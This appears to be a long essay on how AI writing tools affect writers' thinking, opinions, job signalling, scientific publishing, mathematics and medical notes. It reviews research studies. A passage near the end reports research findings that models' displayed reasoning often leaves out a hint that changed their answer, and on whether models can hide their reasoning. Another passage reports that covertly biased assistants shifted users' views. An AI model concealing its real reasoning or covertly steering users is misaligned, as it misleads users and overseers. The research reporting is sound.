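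Think-aloud studies show how people write, but they can't show that writing improved their thinking. Most of the experimental evidence that it does comes from schools. Robert Bangert-Drowns and colleagues (2004) combined 48 comparisons of classes with and without extra writing tasks, and found that writing raised achievement by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD). The benefit was larger when the tasks asked students to reflect on what they did and didn't understand, and smaller when the assignments were longer. Steve Graham and colleagues (2020) found an average gain of 0.30 SD across 56 studies in science, social studies and maths.

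Writing about a subject modestly helps people learn it, but the benefit doesn't come from producing more text. No comparable evidence shows that most of a writer's ideas come from writing, or that writing works better than an hour of arguing with a colleague.

### What the tools are tuned to produce

The maker of a writing tool can count the suggestions that users accept, time how long a document takes, and ask raters which of two versions is better. None of these numbers measures what the writer worked out while writing. The tools do very well on speed and polish. In a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals wrote documents such as press releases and short reports. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent higher.

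Writers' acceptance of generated text is harder to interpret. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 per cent of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases.

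The writers had already done the work, so laziness can't explain much of that preference. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. They may sometimes have been right, but readers who didn't know which version was which rated the same people's views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI version. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers that AI tends to exaggerate their opinions changed neither how often they edited nor how often they preferred its text.

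Röttger and colleagues then tried to fix the model. Telling it to preserve the writer's position didn't help. They succeeded by generating several drafts and using reward models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the draft closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. Writers also preferred the AI paragraph in fewer cases, 48.8 per cent instead of 58.9, probably because the more faithful drafts made the writers seem less confident and less clear. A company that chose between the two versions by how often users accepted the text would keep the one that misrepresents them more.

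How much the AI changed readers' impressions also depended on its input. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's numerical rating and 10.2 when it was given the bullet points. When it was given the writer's full paragraph, the shift fell to 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. Having a list of reasons instead of only a number made little difference, yet many people hand a chatbot a list and assume that the thinking is done. A list leaves out how the reasons fit together and how strongly the writer holds each one, so the model has to make that up.

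### Essays their writers could not quote

If a tool does some of the thinking, the writer's brain activity might change. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had university students spend 20 minutes on essay questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Eighteen students used ChatGPT as their only source, 18 used Google without AI answers, and 18 used neither. All wore caps that recorded *EEG*, the small voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. From these, the team estimated *connectivity*, or how strongly activity in different brain regions is linked.

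The students kept the same tool for three sessions. Brain connectivity was strongest in students who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT, who also felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from an essay they had finished minutes earlier, compared with two in each of the other groups.

Eighteen students came back for a fourth session and wrote again on topics they had already covered, but the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers swapped conditions. Connectivity rose in the former ChatGPT users, but not to the level of students who had worked without tools from the start. It also rose in the students using ChatGPT for the first time, which does not fit well with the idea that the tool simply stops people from thinking.

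The paper, whose subtitle includes the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt", got a great deal of attention. But Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study had not shown "dumbness in the brain". Strong connectivity can mean deep engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. On its project page, the team calls the findings preliminary and notes that the participants came from a few universities close together.

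Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, without explaining how it chose them or fully describing how it corrected for running so many. A "significant connection" in the study was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer of them doesn't show that a group's brains were less active overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the unaided group. Two passages of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also report opposite results for quoting in the fourth session.

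The difficulty with quoting in the earlier sessions is probably the most solid result but also the least surprising, since people remember sentences better when they wrote them. Reciting a sentence is also a weak test of understanding. The researchers asked students about the arguments in their essays too but, as Stanković and colleagues point out, did not report the answers, which would have been much more informative. The Google users quoted their essays as well as the unaided writers did, so using an outside source is not enough to cause the difficulty.

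No one seems to have independently replicated the brain measurements. Only the fourth session bears on lasting harm, and it had nine people switching tools in each direction and no comparison group that revisited a topic with the same tool as before. In Contractor and Reyes's larger trial, students allowed to use AI for a first essay did no worse on a second one without it. That is fairly good evidence against lasting damage from a single use, but it doesn't show what years of use would do.

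### Drifting towards the tool's opinion

An assistant can also change the argument while appearing to tidy the prose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models revise 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had argued that the perks of these cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the conclusion it kept, that America was not ready. It also dropped the "perhaps". Larger models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a writer who asked for a grammar check may not think to check whether the argument has changed.

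Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. The 27 who had a chatbot write much of the text produced neutral essays 69 per cent more often than the group without a chatbot. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were just as satisfied with them. Another 28 had access to the chatbot but used it lightly, for information or criticism, or refused to have it write for them at all. Their essays and answers were much like those of people without AI. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write and also more likely to end up neutral anyway.

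Neutral essays seem to contradict Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI makes writers sound more extreme. The results probably differ because the models in that study always had the writer's position and argued for it, whereas a model given an open question tends to present both sides. In both cases, the text can misstate how sure the writer is.

None of this shows that the writers' own opinions changed. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested directly whether they do in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. For half of the people with an assistant, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and for the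 other half, that it is bad.

People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone, though they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards its side, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but even those who spent four to six minutes moved by 0.20.

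Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media, either alone or with an AI assistant deliberately made to strongly favour or criticise it. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most participants called the suggestions balanced. The result shows that a strongly one-sided assistant can shift opinions, but not whether an ordinary one does. The survey came soon after the writing, so the shift may have faded by the next day.

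*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

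Flower and Hayes would expect people to change their minds while writing, and people might reasonably be persuaded by a good point they hadn't considered. The problem is that these writers mostly didn't know they were hearing one side, so they had no reason to look for the other.

The researchers attribute the shift in opinions to people writing the biased view themselves, since psychologists have long known that stating a view can make someone believe it. That can't fully explain the shift, because Science News Explores reports in *Sneaky* that opinions also changed among people who used none of the suggested text. Perhaps seeing a suggestion while deciding what to say next is enough to change which reasons come to mind. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

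### Is thinking with a tool still thinking?

The philosopher Andy Clark has an answer to many of the worries people have had about tools. In 1998 he and David Chalmers proposed that the mind can extend beyond the head. Their example, which *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* summarises, is Otto, a man with dementia who writes what he learns in a notebook. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto looks it up in his notebook, which does for him what memory does for her. Their *parity principle*, quoted in *Situated Psychology*, is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. On this view, measuring only the brain of a person who writes with ChatGPT leaves out part of the system doing the thinking.

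Some philosophers accept that thinking depends heavily on tools but deny that the tools are parts of the mind, a position *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition. That dispute may not matter much for a writer, because even if Clark is right, an extended mind can reason badly, and Otto's would be worse if somebody else filled his notebook with one-sided arguments. In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto trusts the notebook, always has it with him, and put the entries there himself after accepting them. A memo that someone skims and approves meets few of these conditions. Under the parity principle, we can imagine the memo inside that person's head instead, but if it suddenly appeared there with no memory of the reasons for it, we would call it a hunch and expect them to check it.

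A long exchange with a chatbot is much more likely to count as knowledge transforming. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes students who reframe a problem or drop an assumption because of an AI's reply. A writer who argues with the replies in this way is doing something close to it.

One practical test is whether the writer can explain, defend and revise the text afterwards. Clark could fairly object to taking the tool away first, since Otto would fail without his notebook, so writers should keep whatever tools they would normally have. Someone answering questions in a meeting usually has no time to consult a chatbot, and even with one, they can't look up a reason that nobody had. Shen and Tamkin's quiz for programmers comes closest to this test, and the few people who had AI write all their code did much worse on it than those who worked without AI.

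A lot of writing, such as a letter about a late parcel, passes the test easily because it contains almost nothing to understand. David Joyner sets stricter limits on copying from AI in his classes than students may face at work. He distinguishes code at work, which is valuable if it does its job, from code in a class, which is valuable for what it represents about the student. Many of Noy and Zhang's tasks only had to do a job, so the time saved on them is simply a benefit.

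Help with wording could plausibly also leave someone who struggles with spelling or sentence structure more attention for ideas, but the evidence here is limited. Heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment reported struggling about as much as people without AI.

The case for using these tools is stronger for people writing in a second language. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists and found that early-career non-native speakers of English could need about 50% more time than native speakers to write a paper in English. A Brazilian ecologist who has designed a study, argued about it with colleagues and drafted the paper in Portuguese has done the thinking, and she can defend every claim even if she didn't choose the English words. The danger is an edit like Claude Haiku's, because the people who most need the help are the least likely to notice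 a reversed comparison. It would help her to have the final version translated back into Portuguese and compare it with her draft.

### The same memo, written twice

Suppose a town library has to save £40,000 a year, and its manager must write a one-page memo recommending how. Closing on Mondays would apparently save exactly that. Monday is the quietest day, with 210 visits against an average of 340 on other days. Ending late opening on Thursdays would save another £9,000.

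Ruth writes the first draft herself. She writes that closing on Mondays would inconvenience the fewest people, and then tries to say who they are. One group is a job club of 25 people who have nowhere else with free computers, so she rings its organiser and learns that it could move to Tuesdays. Then she gives the draft to a chatbot and asks what a hostile councillor would say about it. She can already answer most of the objections, but not whether the savings include costs that would continue while the building is closed. She asks the caretaker, who tells her that the nursery upstairs shares the boiler, so the heating will stay on. That reduces the saving to £33,000, so she recommends also ending late opening on Thursdays, which would bring the total saving to £42,000. The memo takes her an hour and a half.

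Colin gives the chatbot the same figures and asks for a memo. The memo is better written than Ruth's. It recommends closing on Mondays and advises the council to consider "community groups affected by the change". Colin reads it, agrees with it, replaces one word and sends it, all in six minutes. A tool that counted accepted text would record complete success with Colin and almost no success with Ruth, because she used none of the chatbot's sentences.

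At the meeting, a councillor asks which community groups the memo means. Ruth can name the job club and say where it will go, while Colin can only say that the council should consider the groups. When another asks whether Wednesday would do instead, Ruth knows which parts of her case depend on Monday and can rework it on the spot. Colin offers to come back with a new version.

Colin could have done better with the same tool by asking what assumptions were behind the £40,000 or which groups it was referring to. A good chatbot might have mentioned the heating unprompted. If the memo had only announced the Christmas opening hours, Ruth would have wasted her ninety minutes. But if the council approves Colin's version without asking anything, it will first learn of a problem from the heating bill for the closed Mondays.

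## Judging understanding by the finished text

A councillor who had read only the two memos would probably have thought Colin knew more about the library than Ruth did, because his memo was better written. Most readers never get to question the writer. An employer reading applications or an editor reading papers has to guess from the text how much the writer understands.

Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that people in many organisations treat the number of words in a report as a sign of effort, the quality of the words as a sign of intelligence, and the absence of errors as a sign of care. He added that anyone with Microsoft's Copilot could now produce a report that passed all these checks with little effort.

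### Why a good letter used to mean something

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his example. Something works as a *costly signal* if people who have a hidden quality can produce it more easily than people who lack it. Stafford points out in *When trusted signals collapse* that biologists use the same idea. Their usual example is the peacock's tail, which a sickly bird lacks the resources to grow.

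Suppose 100 people apply for a programming job, and 20 of them would do it well. A letter that really addresses the job takes a good applicant 20 minutes, because they can see at once what the work involves. It takes anyone else two hours. If sending such a letter improves an applicant's chances by enough to justify an hour's work, the good applicants will write one and the others won't. The employer can then pick out the good applicants even if the letters contain nothing useful.

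Real applicants are less tidy, so say that 16 of the 20 good ones and 8 of the other 80 send a tailored letter. Then a chatbot cuts the time to a minute for everybody, and nearly everybody sends one:

| | Tailored letters from good applicants | Tailored letters from others | Chance that a tailored letter comes from a good applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| After | 19 | 72 | 21% |

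Picking at random from the whole pile would find a good applicant 20 per cent of the time, so the tailored letter has become almost worthless as evidence, even though most letters have improved. A bad letter still counts against its writer, since only one of the nine people who now send one is a good applicant. But rejecting those nine leaves the employer with 91 others to choose from.

A cover letter can still be a useful signal when it becomes somewhat quicker to write. If a spellchecker saved everyone a quarter of their time, stronger applicants would need 15 minutes and weaker ones 90, and the weaker applicants still wouldn't bother. The signal starts to fail when weaker applicants can write a letter in less than the hour they are willing to spend on it. This may be why chatbots have done so much more damage to the cover letter than decades of better word processors did.

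### Cover letters on a freelance site

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so anything that helps sort them is valuable. The study, which covered coding jobs, used a language model to rate how closely each proposal was tailored to the job and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

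Before chatbots, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because they generally took more effort to write and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

After chatbots spread, employers would pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the better-tailored ones tended to take less time to write.

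Galdin and Silbert modelled the freelance market as it was before chatbots, then removed the written proposals, so that employers could judge freelancers only by their prices and profiles. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures are estimates of what would happen if written proposals carried no information and nothing else changed, not observed changes in hiring.

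Able freelancers lose out in the model partly because they tend to have slightly higher costs, so they can't easily compete on price. Their profiles don't help much, because what employers could see there, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the estimated variation in ability. Average wages fall by 5 per cent, and freelancers as a group end up worse off even after counting the time they save on writing. Most of the loss falls on those whose writing used to be an honest signal of their ability. Employers come out very slightly ahead, because cheaper work roughly makes up for worse work.

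Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site and also found that cover letters had become less informative. Employers responded by giving more weight to past work on the platform, which is harder to fake. Over six months, the study found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often jobs and freelancers were matched. The matching result can be reconciled with the simulation, where the hiring rate fell by only 1.5 per cent and most of the harm came from employers hiring different people, which an overall matching rate doesn't measure. The fall in wages in the simulation is harder to reconcile with the study. Relying on past work also puts talented newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have none to show.

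Some parts of a letter may still be informative. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the better letters didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standardised passages, which don't influence recruiters much. Once recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters that people had written themselves more highly. That advantage lasts only as long as recruiters can tell which letters those are.

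### More papers and longer words

Scientists also judge one another partly by prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives, dating from 2018 to June 2024. To find the ones written with AI, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, noted how its word choice differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

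An author counted as an AI user from the first paper that the detector flagged. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, these authors went on to post 36 per cent more papers on arXiv (physics, maths and computing), 53 per cent more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 per cent more on SSRN (social sciences). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 per cent, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. That fits the idea that AI mainly removed the extra effort of writing in a second language.

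Some of the rise may be an artefact of the method. Someone who is posting a lot of papers has more chances to trigger the detector, so the "adoption" date may fall at the start of a busy spell that would have come anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

The second finding is that the link between complex writing and quality reversed in AI-assisted papers. The team measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, so a paper that "utilises methodologies" scores higher than one that "uses methods". It measured quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning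 conference.

In the cover-letter example, readers learn nothing from a signal that anyone can send. A reversal goes further, because it makes ornate prose a bad sign. Perhaps researchers with weak results rely on the chatbot most heavily, or reviewers may simply have recognised the style and marked it down. Publication is also only a proxy for quality, and a paper posted in early 2024 had only a few months to get published. Kusumegi and colleagues say their result "confirms" that complex AI prose often disguises weak science, a stronger claim than these measures support. The result does show fairly convincingly that an editor who still uses elegant, complex prose as a shortcut for judging quality will choose badly.

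In the same study, authors who adopted AI were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and they cited newer work without relying more on famous papers. The tools seem to have helped researchers find sources while making it harder for others to judge what they wrote. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the outsiders who benefited when writing became easier.

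### Work that looks finished

At work, the reader usually can't throw the document away. Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues popularised the word *workslop* in Harvard Business Review in 2025 for AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't move the task forward. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they describe it as unhelpful, incomplete or missing crucial context, so the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it.

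BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, ran the survey behind the article with Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. These figures are impressions, and they depend on employees correctly guessing that a colleague had used AI. The survey also doesn't show how much worse the problem is than before, since people already wasted plenty of time on colleagues' bad reports before AI.

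The essay *Simulacrum of Knowledge Work*, as readers on the forum Hacker News summarise it, argues that checking whether an analysis is right takes almost as much expertise as writing it. Managers have therefore relied on surface clues such as typos and obvious errors, which AI removes. In a passage one reader quotes, the essay adds that developers train models to produce likely text or to please a judge, without testing whether the text is true or useful. Other readers point out that this is already out of date for subjects like maths, where developers can train models on answers that a computer checks.

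One reader in that discussion objects that, in ten years of working with corporate clients, they saw a great deal of tidy, accurate work with no worthwhile ideas. That is surely true, but it doesn't defeat the essay's argument. Another reader replies that typos and factual errors were only ever useful for ruling reports out. Sloppy reports were usually bad, so discarding them saved a lot of time, even though a clean report could also be bad. Almost nothing written with AI looks sloppy, so this filter now rules out very little.

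A third reader points out that people's mistakes tend to have consistent causes. A reviewer who learns that the intern is careful but ignorant, and that the senior colleague with a new baby misses obvious things, knows where to look. An AI may implement a difficult paper perfectly and make a beginner's mistake in the same piece of work, so a reviewer can infer much less about the rest from checking a few pages.

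Barretto (2026), in *Most intellectual labour is proof of work*, claims that most business documents matter very little in themselves. On this account, a contract bid or progress report exists to show that its author has thought carefully about the subject, so generating one with AI defeats the purpose. This describes the library memo well, but not an interface specification, which engineers need in order to connect the wires correctly.

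Reading has not become easier as writing has. An essay quoted in Unsung's *The pipeline of future experts is thinning from both ends* argues that it now takes more effort, because the reader first has to work out what the document was originally about. Often nobody makes that effort. Deloitte's Australian arm refunded part of a A$440,000 fee in October 2025, after an academic checked the references in a report for a government client. Some did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. recompoundai's *Unreviewable Fluency*, whose author used to work at Deloitte, argues that the only unusual part of the story is that an outsider read the report closely.

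In at least one case, this problem eased quickly. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes a software team that used to receive AI-generated reports of security flaws that looked plausible but were wrong. The reports took almost no effort to send, but answering them took a lot of time. Within a few months, better models and better filtering of their output had made such reports a major way of finding real bugs. The team fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Developers can often check a reported flaw by trying to trigger it, so they don't have to filter reports by how convincing they sound, but a strategy memo can't be tested this way.

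### When the answer is correct

The danger discussed so far is that good text can hide bad work, but in mathematics in 2026 the work is good and mathematicians are arguing about what it was for. In early September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million reward. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a week later, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration against how AI companies were going about such work.

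*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration that one of its signatories posted on his blog, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". Solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies that rush to announce solutions skip the work of writing them up carefully, isolating the new methods and crediting earlier work. The signatories argue that if nobody takes up the ideas afterwards, they never really become part of mathematics.

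The signalling argument applies here too, except that a correct proof still establishes its theorem when a chatbot wrote it, whereas a chatbot's cover letter may mislead readers about its sender. But we can no longer infer that someone understands a problem because it has been solved. That inference used to be safe because nobody could solve a problem without understanding it.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives a lovely example of what an attempt can teach. Aged about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. He wrote out the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps:

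| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| And once more | 6, 6 |

The last row is constant, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. For fourth powers, the last row is 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the pattern continues. None of this proved Fermat's theorem, but Gowers understood the subject much better when he later met it in class because he had found it himself. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), compares the loss to searching a library online, where you get the book you wanted but never see what was next to it on the shelf.

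Gowers nevertheless declined to sign, because he doesn't accept that solving problems is only a proxy. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others value understanding because it helps them solve problems. Gowers belongs to the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, whether a theorem is a proxy or the goal depends on the mathematician.

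Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the value of the theorem itself in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Mathematicians routinely use results they haven't fully digested, and some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. If mathematics is partly about finding out what is true, we should welcome a machine that helps us find out more. Nguyen works for one of the companies in question, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. If AI proved it, those results would hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone found the proof illuminating.

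That settles whether a machine's theorem is worth having, but not whether people will still work to understand it. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Ashish K. (2026) accepts that machines can now solve the hardest problems and argues that someone must still see why a result is true and whether it matters. Mathematicians can study a machine's proof afterwards, perhaps with an AI to explain it. But it is unclear who would do this, since the profession has mostly given its prizes and jobs to whoever proved a result first.

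Several critics think the declaration is too kind to the profession on this point. In the second response on Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan observes that departments count papers and citations, and finds it odd to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that the companies' goals are not the mathematicians' goals, but denies that the profession has put understanding first or taken good care of its students. Both are probably right, which makes the problem raised in the declaration more serious, because a field that already rewards theorems has few other standards to rely on when theorems become easy to produce.

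*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) shares the concern about rushed announcements but doesn't see aiming AI at famous problems as the harm. Anyone with access to the models can now do this, and people will do it with or without approval. OpenAI has since set up an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise it on assessing and communicating new results. Their advice could fix the missing credit and hurried write-ups, but it can't do much about a student who never attempts a problem because a machine has already solved it.

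### Asking authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test authors' understanding more directly. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee worries that it will have too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them will be mediocre, and that some speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

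STOC's *Call for Papers* for the 2027 conference limits each author to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, to make people accountable for their work and discourage rushed drafts. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, and every listed author must be human.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Production quality doesn't count. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

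In Spence's terms, the committee has found a signal that is still much easier to produce for people who understand their paper. They can record a decent talk in an afternoon, while anybody else would have to learn the proof first or read out a script. The obvious weakness is that a chatbot can write the script, and a recording can't answer follow-up questions, which is where Colin failed. A live interview would be a better test, but it would take far more of the reviewers' time. The rule may also penalise nervous speakers and people less fluent in English, the group that Kusumegi and colleagues found had gained most from AI's help with writing.

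The number of submissions is also a problem. The previous two conferences each drew about 800, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665, so the five-paper limit did not keep the total within that range, though the total might have been higher without it. If every paper on the list came with a 25-minute video, watching them all once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is feasible, but reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and videos that nobody watches will not deter anyone for long. The committee calls its rules experiments. It will announce its decisions in February 2027, and the talks in June should give some idea of whether the authors it chose can answer questions.

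### Reasoning on display

Chat products now show users a passage of "reasoning", or a summary of it, before the answer. This passage is also generated text, and it may not record how the model reached its conclusion. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far to trust it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A, and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1, and the passages that left it out were longer on average than those that included it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found (2025) that when a model couldn't do a task without writing out intermediate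 steps, those steps usually revealed what it was doing, and the model struggled to hide this without help. Users can therefore trust displayed reasoning more on a long calculation than on a question the model could have answered straight away, but that advantage will shrink as models manage harder problems without writing out the steps.

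## AI notetakers and medical scribes

An AI notetaker records, transcribes and summarizes what people say. People want to remember what they agreed in a meeting and then do it, and to get the right treatment after a doctor's appointment. A record doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes, and some meeting summaries go unread.

### What recording does to memory

Recording something can make it harder to remember. For *Point-and-Shoot Memories* (2013), the psychologist Linda Henkel led students around an art museum and told them to photograph some objects and only look at others. They later remembered the photographed objects less well. Each of her two studies had fewer than 50 students, but several other teams have since found the same effect.

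Cognitive offloading, in which people rely on the camera instead of their memory, can't fully explain why they remember less of what they photograph. In a later experiment described by the British Psychological Society, people remembered a painting less well after photographing it, even though they knew they would have to rely on their own memories in a test. Perhaps handling a camera distracts people from what is in front of them. But when Alixandra Barasch and colleagues (2017) let people choose what to photograph, they remembered more of what they saw, and less of what they heard, than people without a camera.

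Saving information can also help memory. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had students study a list of words in one computer file and then a second list in another. Students remembered more of the second list if they had saved the first. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm explains that people who know they can get the first list back don't have to keep it in mind. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) reports the same benefit on other demanding tasks, and Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect*, found it even when people saved only some of the items.

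The evidence on handwriting is more disputed. Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) reported that students who took lecture notes by hand did better on conceptual questions than students who typed. The usual explanation is that typists can copy the lecturer word for word, while people writing by hand have to choose what matters. Heather Urry and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 142 students in *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet* (2021). The typists again copied more, but they did no worse on the quiz, and pooling eight similar studies gave the same result. Kayla Morehead and colleagues (2019) also tested students who took no notes, and they did about as well as those who did.

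*Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement* (2024) nevertheless found that handwriting had an advantage of about a quarter of a standard deviation across 24 studies. Handwritten notes might be better to study from, which Urry's students had no chance to do. But this explanation is also doubtful, because studying the notes made the groups in Morehead's experiment more alike.

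Applying this to meetings involves some guesswork. Someone who trusts the notetaker may be able to stop thinking about the budget and listen properly to the next item, much as Storm and Stone's students concentrated on their second list. But those students had studied the first list before saving it, whereas a person who answers email throughout the budget discussion gets the same summary as those who listened.

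The summary may also say that Priya will check the supplier's contract by Friday. This helps if Priya meant to do it and would have forgotten, but not if she only said "I could take a look" and never opens the summary. The notetaker's maker can easily count recorded meetings and opened summaries. But to find out whether the product helps with follow-up, it would have to check whether people complete more of their tasks after meetings with a notetaker than after meetings without one.

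### From conversation to signed note

Researchers have studied medical scribes much more thoroughly. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (GAO, 2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, explains how they work. The software records the conversation between doctor and patient, and AI turns it into a written summary. The doctor then checks, corrects and signs the draft. Afterwards a human coder, another AI tool or both convert the note into the standard codes that insurers use to determine what to pay for.

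The doctor uses the signed note at the next visit, a colleague uses it to take over the patient's care, the insurer uses it to check the bill, and a court may use it to judge what the doctor did. A tool can improve the note for one of these readers and make it worse for another. Suppose a patient comes in with a cough and mentions that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets. A three-page note that covers every topic may justify a higher bill and show a lawyer that the doctor asked about chest pain. But the doctor who sees her next month may overlook the line about the tablets, which would have been hard to miss in a four-line note.

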